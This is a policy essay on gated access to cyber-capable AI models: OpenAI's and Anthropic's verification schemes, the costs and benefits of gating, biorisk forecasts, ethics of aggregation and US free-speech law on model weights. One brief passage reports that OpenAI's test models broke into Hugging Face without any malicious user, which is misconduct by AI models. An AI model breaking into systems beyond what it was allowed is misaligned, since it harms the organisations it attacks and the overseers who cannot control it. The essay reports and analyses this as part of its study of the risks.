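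Anthropic relies more on filters. According to its *Claude Mythos 5.2*, the same underlying model is available to the public as Claude Fable 5.2 and only to vetted organisations and professionals as Claude Mythos 5.2. Unlike Mythos, Fable has safeguards that block or limit it on risky topics.

### How the two companies admit people

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026. *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that the company checks people as well as requests because "find vulnerabilities in my code" could come from a careful maintainer or an attacker. In April, OpenAI said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams.

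Under *Project Glasswing* (2026), announced on 7 April, Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to 11 partners, including Apple, Google and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software. It did not plan to offer the model to the public. In June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). On 6 October it opened a wider scheme with three tiers and moved the Glasswing members into the highest one (*Cyber Verification Program*).

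The two schemes compare as follows at the start of December 2026.

| | OpenAI, Trusted Access (Daybreak) | Anthropic, Cyber Verification Program |
|---|---|---|
| Individuals | Lower tier only; adults with a paid plan, an identity check and a hardware security key | Lowest tier only; a paid plan, photo ID and sometimes a live selfie |
| Offensive testing | Approved organisations only | Approved organisations only, with up to 75 users, or 25 in the top tier |
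| Time to a decision | No published target | Two days, two weeks or no target, depending on the tier |
| Records of use | Approval does not change the customer's retention settings | Anthropic must be able to keep them, with exemptions for some organisations |
| After a refusal | Another attempt only if OpenAI offers one | The applicant may reapply after seven days |

OpenAI's programme started wider, but it now gives individuals less access to the newest models. Daybreak Blue relaxes refusals on GPT-6 Sol but leaves the standard safeguards on GPT-6.2 Astra, so independent researchers still face ordinary refusals on the latest model. Anthropic's lowest tier, by contrast, includes Mythos 5.2.

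Anthropic asks for much more evidence from those who want to do offensive testing. An established testing firm can point to an accreditation such as CREST, or to public credit for finding a flaw. A smaller firm without one needs a business registration at least a year old, at least two certified testers, public information about its services, and a redacted report, contract or client reference from the past year. All firms in this tier must also confirm that they use background checks and company-controlled devices. People who test systems alone cannot qualify, even if they are highly skilled.

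Both companies want to see what verified users do. Anthropic keeps Mythos conversations for 30 days by default to look for misuse. It plans to let larger customers store the records in their own cloud while automated monitoring runs there. OpenAI treats retention as separate from approval, though it warned in April that its more permissive models might come with limits on "zero data retention", under which it keeps no copy. Persona, a contractor, holds the ID images for Anthropic's checks, and Anthropic says it can look at them when needed, for example to review an appeal.

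A refused applicant to OpenAI's programme has little recourse. In August its help page said that verification did not support retries or appeals. The November version allows another attempt if the system offers one, but OpenAI says its support staff cannot override a decision or give details about the checks behind it. In a post on OpenAI's user forum, *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, an applicant says they passed the identity check but were told that the account was ineligible, and that support could not find out why. This is a single complaint, but OpenAI has also admitted that it removed some individuals' access to Daybreak Blue because of a technical fault in its own verification process. It asked them to reapply, with no promise that they would get their access back.

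### Why give defenders a head start?

Supporters of gated access say its purpose is to give defenders a dangerous capability before attackers have it, which they call differential access. Defenders can then find and fix flaws before attackers have a model that would find them.

The flaws that Mythos Preview found include a 27-year-old one in the OpenBSD operating system and a 16-year-old one in the video software FFmpeg. Automated tests had run the line of code containing the FFmpeg flaw five million times without catching it. Anthropic reported both flaws to the software's maintainers, who have repaired them.

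A small group of defenders can protect a very large number of people if it maintains widely used software. Anthropic chose partners partly on this basis, and estimated that a major attack on most of those it added in June could affect more than 100 million people. A repair to the Linux kernel also protects hospitals outside Project Glasswing. This is a strong reason to start with a short list, because many people without access still benefit.

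The head start was short, however. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have similar models within 6 to 12 months, but GLM-5.3 caught up with Mythos Preview in August. Anthropic also wrote in June that checking the reports, telling the maintainers and repairing the code had become slower than finding flaws. The pace of repairs would therefore have limited the benefit of a longer head start.

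Glasswing also gave a head start to very few. Anthropic wrote in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools. Even if that meant only 200,000, Glasswing's roughly 200 members were about one in a thousand. Other security teams could not apply for Mythos-class models through the verification programme until October, more than a month after GLM-5.3's weights came out.

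### Baloo's objection

Jaya Baloo, chief operating and security officer at Aisle, thinks gating AI models tends to slow defenders more than attackers. In Help Net Security's interview *Who pays when you gate cyber-capable AI models?*, she first makes the case for gating. A capable model makes years of expertise available to anyone, so the worry is less about elite government hackers, who already have such skills, than about everyone else. Restricting the model raises costs and buys time, much as export controls on advanced hardware do.

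She objects that security work does not divide into attack and defence. A defender has to understand how an attack works to judge how urgent a flaw is, so both require the same ability. She compares gating with the American export controls on encryption in the 1990s, which she thinks mainly delayed defenders. Defenders are short of time, people and tools and must work within budgets and purchasing rules, while attackers have few such constraints.

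She argues that restricting access is unfair to small organisations. A large company that cannot use a model has specialists who can do some of the work instead, but a small company or a town council has no one to do it, so it would have benefited most from the model. Restricting access can therefore widen the gap between large and small organisations.

The first lists of participants fit this worry. OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) names 17 companies that had joined Trusted Access, eight of which are banks or asset managers. Five of the 17, including JPMorgan Chase and Cisco, were also launch partners of Glasswing. There are innocent reasons for the overlap, since large firms are easy to verify and have much to protect, but it means the best-defended companies got the new tools first.

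Both companies have since committed credits to address this. OpenAI committed $10 million, some of which went to small security firms, and Anthropic committed up to $100 million for Glasswing. Nonprofits and open-source maintainers can also apply to OpenAI for subsidised access. Axios' *OpenAI rolls out more capable version of cyber model* (2026) reports that since June OpenAI has also let approved security vendors build its models into their products. This probably matters most for a small hospital, which is unlikely to complete an application but may already pay a vendor to watch its network. Anthropic also allows vendors to do security work for customers, but it approves each service separately.

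Baloo's example complicates her case. She mentions that AI-generated reports of flaws have overwhelmed volunteers who maintain free software, and that the maintainer of curl, a widely used tool for moving data between computers, was taking a month off from reviewing them. Wider access to models that find flaws would produce more of these reports. These maintainers need help sorting the reports and repairing the flaws, which Anthropic's and OpenAI's ordinary models already provide with few restrictions.

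She offers no measurements, and encryption is only a partial parallel. Strong encryption protects its user without helping anyone break into other people's computers, so restricting it greatly harmed defenders and achieved little. A model that writes working attacks gives an attacker a new capability, at least until an open model can do the same.

### What an identity check cannot show

Verifying a user's identity does not reveal what they intend to do. An employee with a clean record can sell access, and a legitimate security firm can have a dishonest client. OpenAI acknowledges on its application page that the checks cannot prevent all misuse, though it expects them to reduce the risk considerably when combined with its other safeguards.

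The checks still link each request to a name, like Mill's register of poison sales, so the company can identify and exclude a misuser. They also deter would-be criminals who are unwilling to show identification. Requirements such as hardware keys, which a thief cannot copy over the internet, guard against a different danger, an attacker taking over an honest user's account.

Verifying users does not prevent harm caused by the model itself. OpenAI warns that models with reduced safeguards carry risks from misalignment as well as misuse, and its test models broke into Hugging Face in July with no malicious user involved. A verified defender who gives such a model free access to a network could cause the same kind of accident. For that reason, OpenAI advises customers to run these models in an isolated environment, define which systems they may access and have a person supervise risky steps.

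### The gate compared with a ban and with open access

The earlier example of 10,000 people who ask a model to search for software flaws can show the tradeoff in limiting access to verified users. Suppose that ten of them are attackers, that no other model has this ability, and that the check stops seven attackers but wrongly keeps out one honest user in twenty. All these numbers are invented.

| Rule | Attackers who get the ability | Honest users who lose it |
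|---|---|---|
| Refuse everyone | 0 | 9,990 |
| Admit verified users | 3 | About 500 |
| Answer everyone | 10 | 0 |

The gate denies access to about 71 honest users for each attacker it stops. Refusing everyone would stop three more attackers but shut out about 9,490 more honest users, or more than 3,100 for each additional attacker stopped. Refusing everyone is therefore proportionate only if those three attackers could do far greater harm. That is conceivable in biology but hard to believe for most computer crime.

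The gate's advantage depends on how many honest people pass. If it turned away half of them, it would exclude about 710 honest people for each attacker stopped. The advantage also depends on whether an open model of similar ability is available. If one is, perhaps five of the seven blocked attackers would switch to it, and excluding the same 500 honest people would stop only two attackers. Some of the excluded users could switch too.

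These figures don't include the burden on people who are admitted. OpenAI's individual applicants must register two secure ways of signing in and save recovery keys, and the account then stops accepting passwords. These steps are sensible protection for a powerful tool and take perhaps an hour. Timing may be a bigger burden. A two-day target is quick for a routine application, but the wait would have lasted most of the weekend when the intruder moved through Hugging Face's networks. Gated access helps an incident responder only if approval comes before the incident, so defenders who might ever need the tools should apply now, and companies should admit people who can't yet name a specific use.

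### Anthropic's pause of November 2026

Verifying users does not change the public filters, which Anthropic judged inadequate. On 30 November Dario Amodei announced that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its systems for detecting and preventing misuse reached a higher standard, according to Business Today's *Anthropic delays next AI model training by six weeks*. He also delayed training of the next model by six weeks, a separate step that he said was not a response to any incident.

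Anthropic had expected something like this difficulty. It wrote in June that neither it nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had built safeguards strong enough for Mythos-level abilities to be released to everyone. It later released the Fable models behind strict filters. Tightening those filters further would cause more false refusals, which Anthropic can avoid by waiting for better filters.

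The pause doesn't burden customers much, because they keep the models they have, including Fable 5.2, which came out earlier that month, and can buy a rival's newer one. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that Amodei called the delays costly, which suggests that the company is giving up income by pausing. That makes its safety argument for the pause more credible than the argument for gated access that it charges for.

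The benefit of Anthropic's pause is harder to judge, because misusers will go to a rival if it sells an equally capable model with weaker filters. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that OpenAI had taken a similar step in August, when it delayed its Astra model after tests found critical hacking abilities. OpenAI has since released Astra, with full safeguards for the public and reduced refusals for Daybreak Red. Anthropic's pause ends when the filters are good enough, which is better than an arbitrary date only if outsiders can tell when that has happened. They could if Anthropic published a target, such as independent testers failing to get round the filters within a set number of hours.

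### What would make a gate proportionate?

The first requirement is published criteria that applicants can check themselves against. Anthropic comes fairly close. Its page lists the documents each kind of applicant needs, and an October version also explained why it might reject an organisation, including doubts about whom the organisation's work is ultimately for. Anthropic is more cautious about firms that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. OpenAI promised "clear, objective criteria" in April, but it now considers, among other factors, an applicant's ability to strengthen the wider security community. Unlike a famous researcher, an unknown one cannot tell whether they meet that test.

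Decisions should come quickly, and applicants should keep any lower access they qualify for while they wait. Anthropic allows this for organisations that apply for its higher tiers. Its two-week target for reviewing offensive testers is reasonable for a planned test, though the company says these reviews now take longer because of high demand. A review process designed for a few hundred applicants will slow down as thousands apply, and without enough staff, the delays will restrict access even though nobody decided to restrict it.

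A refused applicant should learn the reason and have a different person review the decision. OpenAI has some reason for secrecy, because a detailed explanation would help fraudsters improve their next attempt. But it could give a category, such as "the document did not match the name" or "this account's past use raised concerns", without revealing much. An honest applicant could then fix the first problem and contest the second. Without reasons, the people OpenAI removed because of its own technical fault could not have discovered the mistake if the company had missed it.

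The same applies when a company withdraws access. Anthropic's terms let it narrow or withdraw access "in our sole discretion" if it sees activity that breaks its policies. OpenAI's contract for business users is broader and lets it suspend a customer without a refund to protect the security of its services "or its business". Protecting its business is a lawful reason for a company to drop a customer, but it is not the aim that justifies gated access, and a user who depends on the tool in an emergency should not lose it for that reason. Giving advance notice, except where the company suspects an attack in progress, would be a small burden.

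Limits on how a provider handles data matter because the records of a security team's work describe its employer's weak points. Under a proportionate gate, the provider would keep these records for a fixed period, use them only to look for misuse and let a person read them only after an automated flag. Anthropic's plan to leave the records in the customer's own cloud would be better, and would also open access to organisations that cannot send such material outside. Today's rule excludes those organisations unless they already have an exemption.

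Students and independent researchers need their own route because companies prefer applicants who can show a business registration. OpenAI and Anthropic both admit individuals to their lowest tier, which covers much of what a student would do. For offensive work, a university can apply to Anthropic as an organisation and name its own team. Companies could also offer a closed practice network where anyone who has passed an identity check may use the full model against dummy targets. These accounts would pose little danger if the network were properly isolated, because users could not reach real systems. However, OpenAI's failed test shows that isolation cannot be taken for granted.

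Finally, a gate should have an end date, or at least a date by which the company must justify it again. The natural time for this is when an open model with the same ability is released. After that, refusing requests from verified or unverified users stops few attackers, while honest users still face delays. A six-month review cycle would suit computer security, since open models lag closed ones by roughly that long. Biology needs a slower schedule, and Anthropic already runs a separate verification programme for life scientists.

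## How should a small chance of great harm be weighed against many ordinary losses?

Even a well-run gate places some burden on honest users, so whoever imposes it has to decide whether the harm it prevents justifies that burden. This is the balancing step of the proportionality test. For AI, it means comparing small, frequent and almost certain losses with an enormous harm that may never happen.

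### A break-even calculation

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a gate costs 1 million legitimate users $50 each a year in time, fees and weaker answers, $50 million in total. Without the gate, 100 people would try to misuse the model, and each would have a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing $10 billion of harm. The expected harm is 100 × 1/10,000 × $10 billion, or $100 million a year. The gate is therefore worth its cost if it prevents more than half of that expected harm.

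If the harm were $100 billion instead, the expected harm would be $1 billion, and the gate would need to stop only 5% of it. The required share changes tenfold with the assumed size of the harm, which nobody can observe, even though the gate and its users stay the same.

| Input | In the example | How well anyone knows it |
|---|---|---|
| Honest users affected | 1 million | The company can count them |
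| Yearly cost to each | $50 | Surveys and experiments could estimate it |
| Would-be misusers | 100 | Unknown, since most never reveal themselves |
| Yearly chance that each succeeds | 1 in 10,000 | Unknown for attacks that have never happened |
| Harm from one success | $10 billion | Roughly known for past break-ins and epidemics |
| Share of harm the gate stops | Must exceed 50% | Partly testable, but misusers may switch models |

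If the estimates of the number of misusers, their chance of success and the harm could each be three times too high or too low, the expected harm could be anywhere from about $4 million to $2.7 billion. At the low end even a perfect gate costs more than it saves, but at the high end stopping 2% of the harm is enough to cover the gate's cost.

A measure can also prevent more harm than it costs and still be the wrong choice. In the $100 billion version, suppose the gate stops 60% of the expected harm for $50 million, while a total ban stops 65% for $500 million. The ban is better than no limit, because it prevents $650 million of expected harm. But it costs $450 million more than the gate and prevents only $50 million more of that harm.

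### What forecasters expect of epidemics

Biology is where people have tried hardest to estimate the missing inputs. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 survey, *Forecasting LLM-enabled biorisk and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 general forecasters with strong records estimated the chance that humans would cause an epidemic killing more than 100,000 people in 2028. They also estimated it under various assumptions about AI.

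| Assumption | Median expert's forecast for 2028 |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3% |
| AI matches a top team of virologists on a written test of laboratory troubleshooting | 1.5% |
| AI enables half of non-experts to make influenza virus | 1.25% |
| The same, with safeguards | 0.4% |

The last row combines three safeguards. The most capable models would have closed weights, companies would add protections against jailbreaks, and major economies would require DNA suppliers to screen customers and orders. The institute's summary reports only the combined effect, so it doesn't show how much closed weights contribute.

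If the estimates are taken at face value, the package cuts the yearly chance by 0.85 percentage points, which for an epidemic of 100,000 deaths means 850 fewer expected deaths a year, and more for a larger one. Righetti (2025), in *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, equates 12,000 expected deaths with roughly $100 billion, or about $8 million each. At that rate the package prevents about $7 billion of harm a year, enough to justify a yearly cost of $50 each to 140 million people. If DNA screening accounted for four-fifths of the benefit, the remaining benefit from the limits on models would still justify that cost for 28 million people.

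The forecasts are much less reliable than the arithmetic. By April 2025 OpenAI's o3 had matched the top virologists on the written test, a result most participants had not expected until after 2030. If the 1.5% forecast were reliable, the risk should already have risen fivefold.

A later experiment gives a reason to doubt that. The nonprofit Active Site gave 153 novices eight weeks to complete laboratory tasks of the kind involved in reconstructing a virus. Of those with access to AI models, 5.2% finished the three core tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, according to *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* by Parry, Williams and colleagues. The median forecaster had expected 27% with AI and 12% without. After learning the result, the median forecaster lowered their estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3%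 to 0.2%. If AI had made the novices five times as successful, the estimate would have been about 0.7%.

The trial used models from mid-2025, and only four or five people in each group succeeded. It could easily have missed a modest benefit, and it is weak evidence about the far stronger models of late 2026. Repeating it with current models would probably do more to settle the balancing question than another survey would.

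Forecasters also disagree more widely than the medians show. In the first survey by Parry and colleagues, a quarter of forecasters put the risk at 0.005% or less, and another quarter at 1% or more, at least 200 times as high. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) reports forecasts of the chance that an engineered pathogen will kill more than 1% of the world's population by 2050. Forecasters with strong general records put it at 1.5%, and biosecurity experts, of whom there were only 14, put it at 8%.

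Righetti estimates the risk in steps. He starts with the number of people who have various levels of training, then estimates how many could make a virus in a laboratory, how many could carry out the rest of a plan undetected, how many would try in a given year, how often a release would become an epidemic and how many people would die. If AI enabled another 10% of science and engineering graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza, and also helped with planning, he estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to about 1% (range 0.15% to 13%).

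The number of people who would attempt an attack is one of the least certain inputs. Righetti's high estimate for science graduates is 100 times his low one. He also warns that the inputs can rise together, because more people may attempt an attack if it becomes easier.

A gate on dangerous biology would be worth its cost even if Righetti's estimate of the added harm, about $100 billion a year, were far too high. If the true figure were a hundredth of that, a $50 million gate would need to prevent only 5% of the harm to break even. But the same calculation seems to justify almost any restriction, so each stricter measure needs its own comparison of benefits and losses. Righetti thinks the risk "demands action, but not overreaction", and compares a sensible response to requiring seat belts instead of banning cars.

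### What waiting is worth

A developer can release withheld weights later but cannot take back published ones, and an ordinary cost-benefit comparison leaves this out. Environmental economists met the same problem with forests, since a landowner who clears one today loses the chance to learn what was in it. OECD's *Quasi-option value* explains that postponing an irreversible decision has a value of its own if the delay brings useful information, and that this value can change the decision.

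Suppose publishing a model's weights would be worth $50 million to users in each of the next two half-years, but there is a 10% chance that the model has a dangerous ability that would cause $600 million of harm after publication. Publishing today is then worth $100 million minus an expected $60 million, or $40 million. Never publishing is worth nothing, so a simple comparison of expected values favours publishing today.

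The developer could instead spend six months testing and then publish only if the model is safe. That gives up the first $50 million but leaves a 90% chance of gaining the second $50 million without the harm, which is worth $45 million. Waiting is $5 million better, and that difference is the quasi-option value.

The result depends almost entirely on what share of dangerous models the test catches. If it caught only half, waiting would be worth $17.5 million, far less than publishing today. With these numbers, waiting is worth more than publishing today only if the test catches more than about 91%. A pause during which nobody learns anything only delays the benefits, unless defenders use the time to prepare.

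Waiting can do irreversible harm too. The OECD's example is climate policy, where postponing action until the science improves allows more warming. Withholding an AI model could keep defenders from finding a software flaw or delay a vaccine by a year, causing damage that releasing the model later would not repair. The OECD also cites a study of Costa Rican forests in which quasi-option value mattered considerably less than estimating the ordinary values accurately. The same may be true of AI models, whose ordinary benefits nobody has measured well.

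Koh and Sanguanmoo (*Technology Speed Limits*, 2026) model two ways of learning about a technology. Wider use reveals its effects but may spread something dangerous that nobody can withdraw. Waiting also reveals some dangers, but it delays the gains. They assume that a firm may know more than the regulator and may care less about harm to others. Under those conditions, the safest policy is for the regulator to cap how far the technology may spread by each date and revise the cap as evidence arrives.

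Publishing weights takes a model from limited to unlimited use in a day, so the nearest equivalent for AI is a staged release. But the analysis covers only one firm, so it leaves out rivals that can publish their own weights.

### Whether wide access helps attackers or defenders

*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) proposes that technologies with both good and bad uses should be spread widely if they favour defence, and held back if they favour attack and could cause a catastrophe. Engineered pathogens belong in the second group, because a virus copies itself while researchers are still looking for a treatment. In Anthropic's July statement, Amodei cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that hurried COVID-19 vaccines into use, as an example of how slow even a rushed defence is. Many of the people who would use advanced biology for defence work in laboratories that a company can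 verify, so gated access can preserve much of the benefit.

Computer security is harder to classify. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) draws on work by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe about what happens as attackers and defenders both invest more. At low levels of investment, the increase helps attackers, because the defender has probably missed whatever flaw they find, but at high enough levels the defender can find nearly every flaw first. AI could bring a well-run company to that point, but an organisation that doesn't invest in defence becomes an easier target.

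Other researchers expect attackers to benefit more than defenders. *Frontier AI's Impact on the Cybersecurity Landscape* (2025) points out that an attacker whose AI fails can try again, whereas one missed attack can defeat a defender. Security fixes also take time to install, and companies hesitate to let unreliable AI run critical equipment.

*Cybersecurity AI* (2025) reports some evidence on the other side, from live contests in which AI agents attacked and defended computer systems. When the researchers counted only defences that kept the systems running, the defenders' success rate did not differ significantly from the attackers' rate of getting in. This does not prove that the rates are equal, and each defender in a contest, unlike most hospitals, has an agent ready and a small system to protect.

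Defenders may fall behind even if AI improves attack and defence equally. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models software flaws as a queue, which flaws join when they appear and leave when they are repaired. Attackers gather around the flaws, and those already exploiting a flaw draw in others. In one scenario, AI improves attack and defence in proportion and repair keeps pace, but the search for flaws does not, so attackers pull ahead. A model that finds flaws addresses that bottleneck, if defenders can get it.

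The industry's stronger argument for open weights is that they help defenders. The open letter that Microsoft (2026) organised concedes that open weights carry distinct risks, but argues that defenders need models comparable to those attackers use. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) quotes a similar argument from NVIDIA, that defenders respond more slowly if they cannot run and adapt a model themselves. Hugging Face's experience in July supports this. But Woodward and Rogoyski note that the advantage goes to those who can obtain, afford and operate the best systems, and free weights do not provide the staff to operate them.

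Cyber harm is common enough to measure. Victims reported nearly $21 billion in cybercrime losses to the FBI in 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), experts' median forecast for these reported losses in 2031 was $46 billion if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. Many forecasters expected deception, such as faked voices and personalised messages, to drive much of the increase, and a limit on finding software flaws would not prevent that. Governments can tighten or loosen cyber limits as losses change, but they have no such feedback on engineered epidemics, so early limits are easier to defend in biology.

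### Adding up losses or comparing complaints

Break-even calculations add everyone's losses together. The philosopher T. M. Scanlon rejects that method in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He imagines Jones, a man trapped under equipment in a television station's transmitter room and suffering painful electric shocks. Rescuers can free him at once only by interrupting a World Cup match. Scanlon thinks they must interrupt it however many people are watching, because no viewer's loss is nearly as bad as Jones's suffering. On his view, an act is wrong if people could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and each person objects only on their own behalf.

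A user who loses $50 because of the gate has only a weak complaint, and it is no stronger if a million users lose the same amount. Someone who dies in an epidemic that the gate would have prevented has a very strong complaint. Comparing individual losses after the event therefore strongly favors the gate.

The comparison can reverse if it is made before anyone knows who the victims will be. Johann Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and Social Risk*, defends discounting each person's complaint by the chance that the harm will reach them. If 850 expected deaths a year are spread evenly over 8 billion people, each person's risk is about 1 in 9 million. At $8 million per death, avoiding that risk is worth less than a dollar a year to each person, so the user who loses $50 has the larger complaint. Adding up the losses across everyone favours the gate again, because the 8 billion small risks total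 about $7 billion and the gate costs $50 million.

Alastair Norcross's *Comparing Harms* (1997) defends adding up small losses across many people. A lower national speed limit would save lives and cost each driver only some convenience, yet most people do not think a government must impose one. Anyone who agrees with them already accepts that many small losses can together outweigh some deaths. It is hard to see how a government could set any general rule on risk without adding up losses in this way.

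Scanlon's approach nevertheless shows how heavily filters burden a few professions, which a total hides. A gate that costs 1 million people $50 each and a gate that costs 1,000 researchers $50,000 each both cost $50 million, but a researcher who loses a project has a serious complaint. *How Should We Aggregate Competing Claims?* (Voorhoeve, 2014) takes a middle position and adds up only those claims that are serious enough to compare with the strongest claim on the other side. On that view, a million minor delays would not count against an epidemic, but delays to vaccine research that cost lives would. Giving the people who lose most a route through the gate should therefore take priority over reducing the average user's inconvenience.

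### Restricting people for what others might do

Gated access also burdens innocent people because of what a few others might do. Philosophers have debated this problem mostly in the case of guns, to which MacCarthy compared banned models. In *Is There a Right to Own a Gun?*, Michael Huemer (2003) defends a right to own guns, partly for self-defence. He argues that a ban would be justified only if the harms of ownership were many times greater than the benefits. He compares a ban to an accomplice taking away a victim's gun before the murderer arrives.

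If honest users' losses counted ten times over for this reason, the $50 million gate would have to prevent $500 million of expected harm to be justified. It could not do so in the first version of the example, where the expected harm was only $100 million. In the $100 billion version, it would have to prevent half the expected harm instead of 5%.

A company that cannot use a model to investigate a break-in resembles the disarmed victim in Huemer's argument, but somebody who must show identification first does not, because they can still use the model. The extra weight therefore applies mainly to bans and to gates that turn honest people away.

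Jeff McMahan (2012) argues in *Why Gun 'Control' Is Not Enough* that private guns make people less safe as a group. As more people arm themselves, the police lose power and the unarmed feel they must buy guns too. Cyber capabilities are somewhat similar, since defenders need strong models partly because attackers have them. But published weights are harder to take out of circulation than guns.

Hugh LaFollette (2000), in *Gun Control*, suggests holding owners strictly liable for harm done with their guns and requiring insurance. A publisher of weights could insure against some computer crime in the same way and would learn something about the risk from the premium, but no insurer could pay for a pandemic.

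### Precaution and its critics

People who distrust all these estimates often appeal to precaution, which means acting against a possible catastrophe before the evidence is complete. In *Laws of Fear* (2005), Cass Sunstein objects that a strong version of this principle forbids every option, because restricting and not restricting both carry risks. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* (2015), Daniel Steel replies that if a merely possible harm is enough to justify a restriction, an equally plausible harm from the restriction must count against it.

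Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments. If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) argues for accepting more of the risk of waiting. Under its proposal, governments would permit powerful open models by default and restrict them only on reasonably confident evidence of a danger that less burdensome measures cannot reduce. Banks, security firms and DNA suppliers would provide some of the protection, and the government could, if necessary, require outside evaluations before release.

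The article's claim that the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages was plausible in August 2025, but GLM-5.3 can now build complete attacks that exploit browser flaws. The article's case for requiring evidence before limiting access is stronger, because limits cause real losses to honest users. However, nobody may ever have a confident estimate of the chance of a first AI-assisted epidemic, so a rule that always requires one would exclude limits on biological capabilities in advance.

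Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 blog essay, proposes waiting for the first serious harm. It argues that governments hate preparing for disasters but react strongly after them. It predicts that criminals would do billions of dollars of damage with open models, and that governments would then impose limits long before the internet collapsed. It also expects AI to make biological attacks twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would serve as a warning.

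The paper concedes the main objection, that such attacks are rare and AI progresses quickly, so there may be no small attack to serve as a warning before a large one. A ban imposed after a warning would also leave every earlier copy in circulation. Waiting for a warning suits computer crime, where warnings are frequent and most damage is repairable, far better than it suits epidemics.

### The risk of concentrating power

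Steel's requirement matters most for the danger that restrictions could leave a few companies or governments in control of a technology everybody depends on. AI Frontiers calls this "digital feudalism", in which businesses and public agencies rent their tools from a handful of firms and cannot inspect or adapt them. Astral Codex Ten likewise contrasts independent farmers with serfs. Tse and colleagues want strict tests for the most capable open models, but they still list the spread of power beyond a few countries and laboratories among the four main benefits of open weights.

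Open weights limit this power only partly, because they do not give users the means to train the next model. Companies with enough money and chips therefore keep the lead. Amodei mainly fears that an authoritarian government will build a superior model in secret and use it for war and repression. Neither publishing nor withholding other models' weights would do much to prevent that.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the median expert gave a roughly 25% chance that, if AI progresses rapidly, two of the eight democracies among the ten largest economies will become authoritarian by 2040. This forecast does not cover whether limits on open weights would raise or lower the risk.

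Leaving the risk out of the sum would still treat it as zero. Suppose that a permanent restriction raised the yearly chance of a political disaster costing $10 trillion by 1 in 10,000. That would add $1 billion of expected harm a year, as much as all the misuse in the $100 billion version of the example. Nobody could measure a change that small, or the misusers' chance of success.

The risk depends on the kind of limit. If one company restricts access to one ability until an open model catches up, that hardly changes who holds power. A permanent licensing system could change it a great deal, especially if the same officials decided which companies may offer capable models and which customers may use them.

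## What would the United States Constitution allow?

American courts have long distrusted systems in which officials decide in advance who may publish, and a permanent licence for capable AI models could look like one. Whether that distrust applies depends largely on whether model weights are speech, which the Supreme Court has not decided. If they are not, a legislature needs only a rational reason to restrict them, unless the restriction also burdens people who use models to speak or learn.

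### What courts have decided about code

The nearest precedents concern encryption. In the 1990s the US government required a licence to export strong encryption software, and posting a program online counted as exporting it. Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student in mathematics at Berkeley, wanted to publish an encryption program called Snuffle and a paper explaining it. The State Department refused permission for both.

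Bernstein sued and won. The trial judge held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, is as expressive as mathematical or musical notation. In 1999 a panel of the federal appeals court for the western states agreed, and added that source code remains protected even though a computer can run it. The panel did not decide whether object code, the ones and zeros that the computer executes, is also protected. The full court then withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, but the government let Bernstein publish before the rehearing took place. Other judges still cite the opinion, although it is not binding.

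Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs for a course he taught. In Junger v. Daley (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. But it said judges should apply intermediate scrutiny and take account of what the program can do. It sent the case back without deciding whether the export rules met that standard.

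Universal City Studios v. Corley (2001) shows that First Amendment protection for code can be weak. A hacker magazine published a program that unlocked the copy protection on DVDs. The court accepted that the program was speech but upheld an order against distributing it, because the order targeted what the program did to a DVD rather than any idea it conveyed.

Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, reads the cases more narrowly than the Silicon Valley slogan "code is speech" suggests. On this reading, code can be speech, but a court still has to ask whether the government is restricting what the code expresses or what it does.

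### Are weights speech?

Rozenshtein, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, argues that the First Amendment does not protect weights. A programmer can understand the idea behind source code by reading it, but even a skilled engineer learns nothing from reading billions of numbers. People publish weights mainly so that computers can run them, which makes them more like object code than like Bernstein's program.

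One argument for treating weights as speech is that sharing them is the best way to show how a model works. Rozenshtein borrows a reply from the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who pointed out that handing over a padlock is also the best way to explain it, and that people can learn a lot about bank robbery by robbing a bank. If something were speech whenever people could learn about it this way, everything would be speech. Weights might also count as scientific data, but Rozenshtein answers that people mostly use them to operate a machine rather than to describe the world.

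The lawyer Michel Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, reaches the opposite conclusion about language models. He separates the algorithms, which carry out steps, from the weights, which are data representing a huge body of human speech. Developers choose that text and decide how much each part counts. In Moody v. NetChoice (2024), the Supreme Court treated a website's choices in compiling other people's speech as expression, even when software applies them. Paradis thinks developers' choices should be treated the same way, since a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. He doesn't think it matters that nobody can read the weights directly, since nobody can read the pits on a compact disc either.

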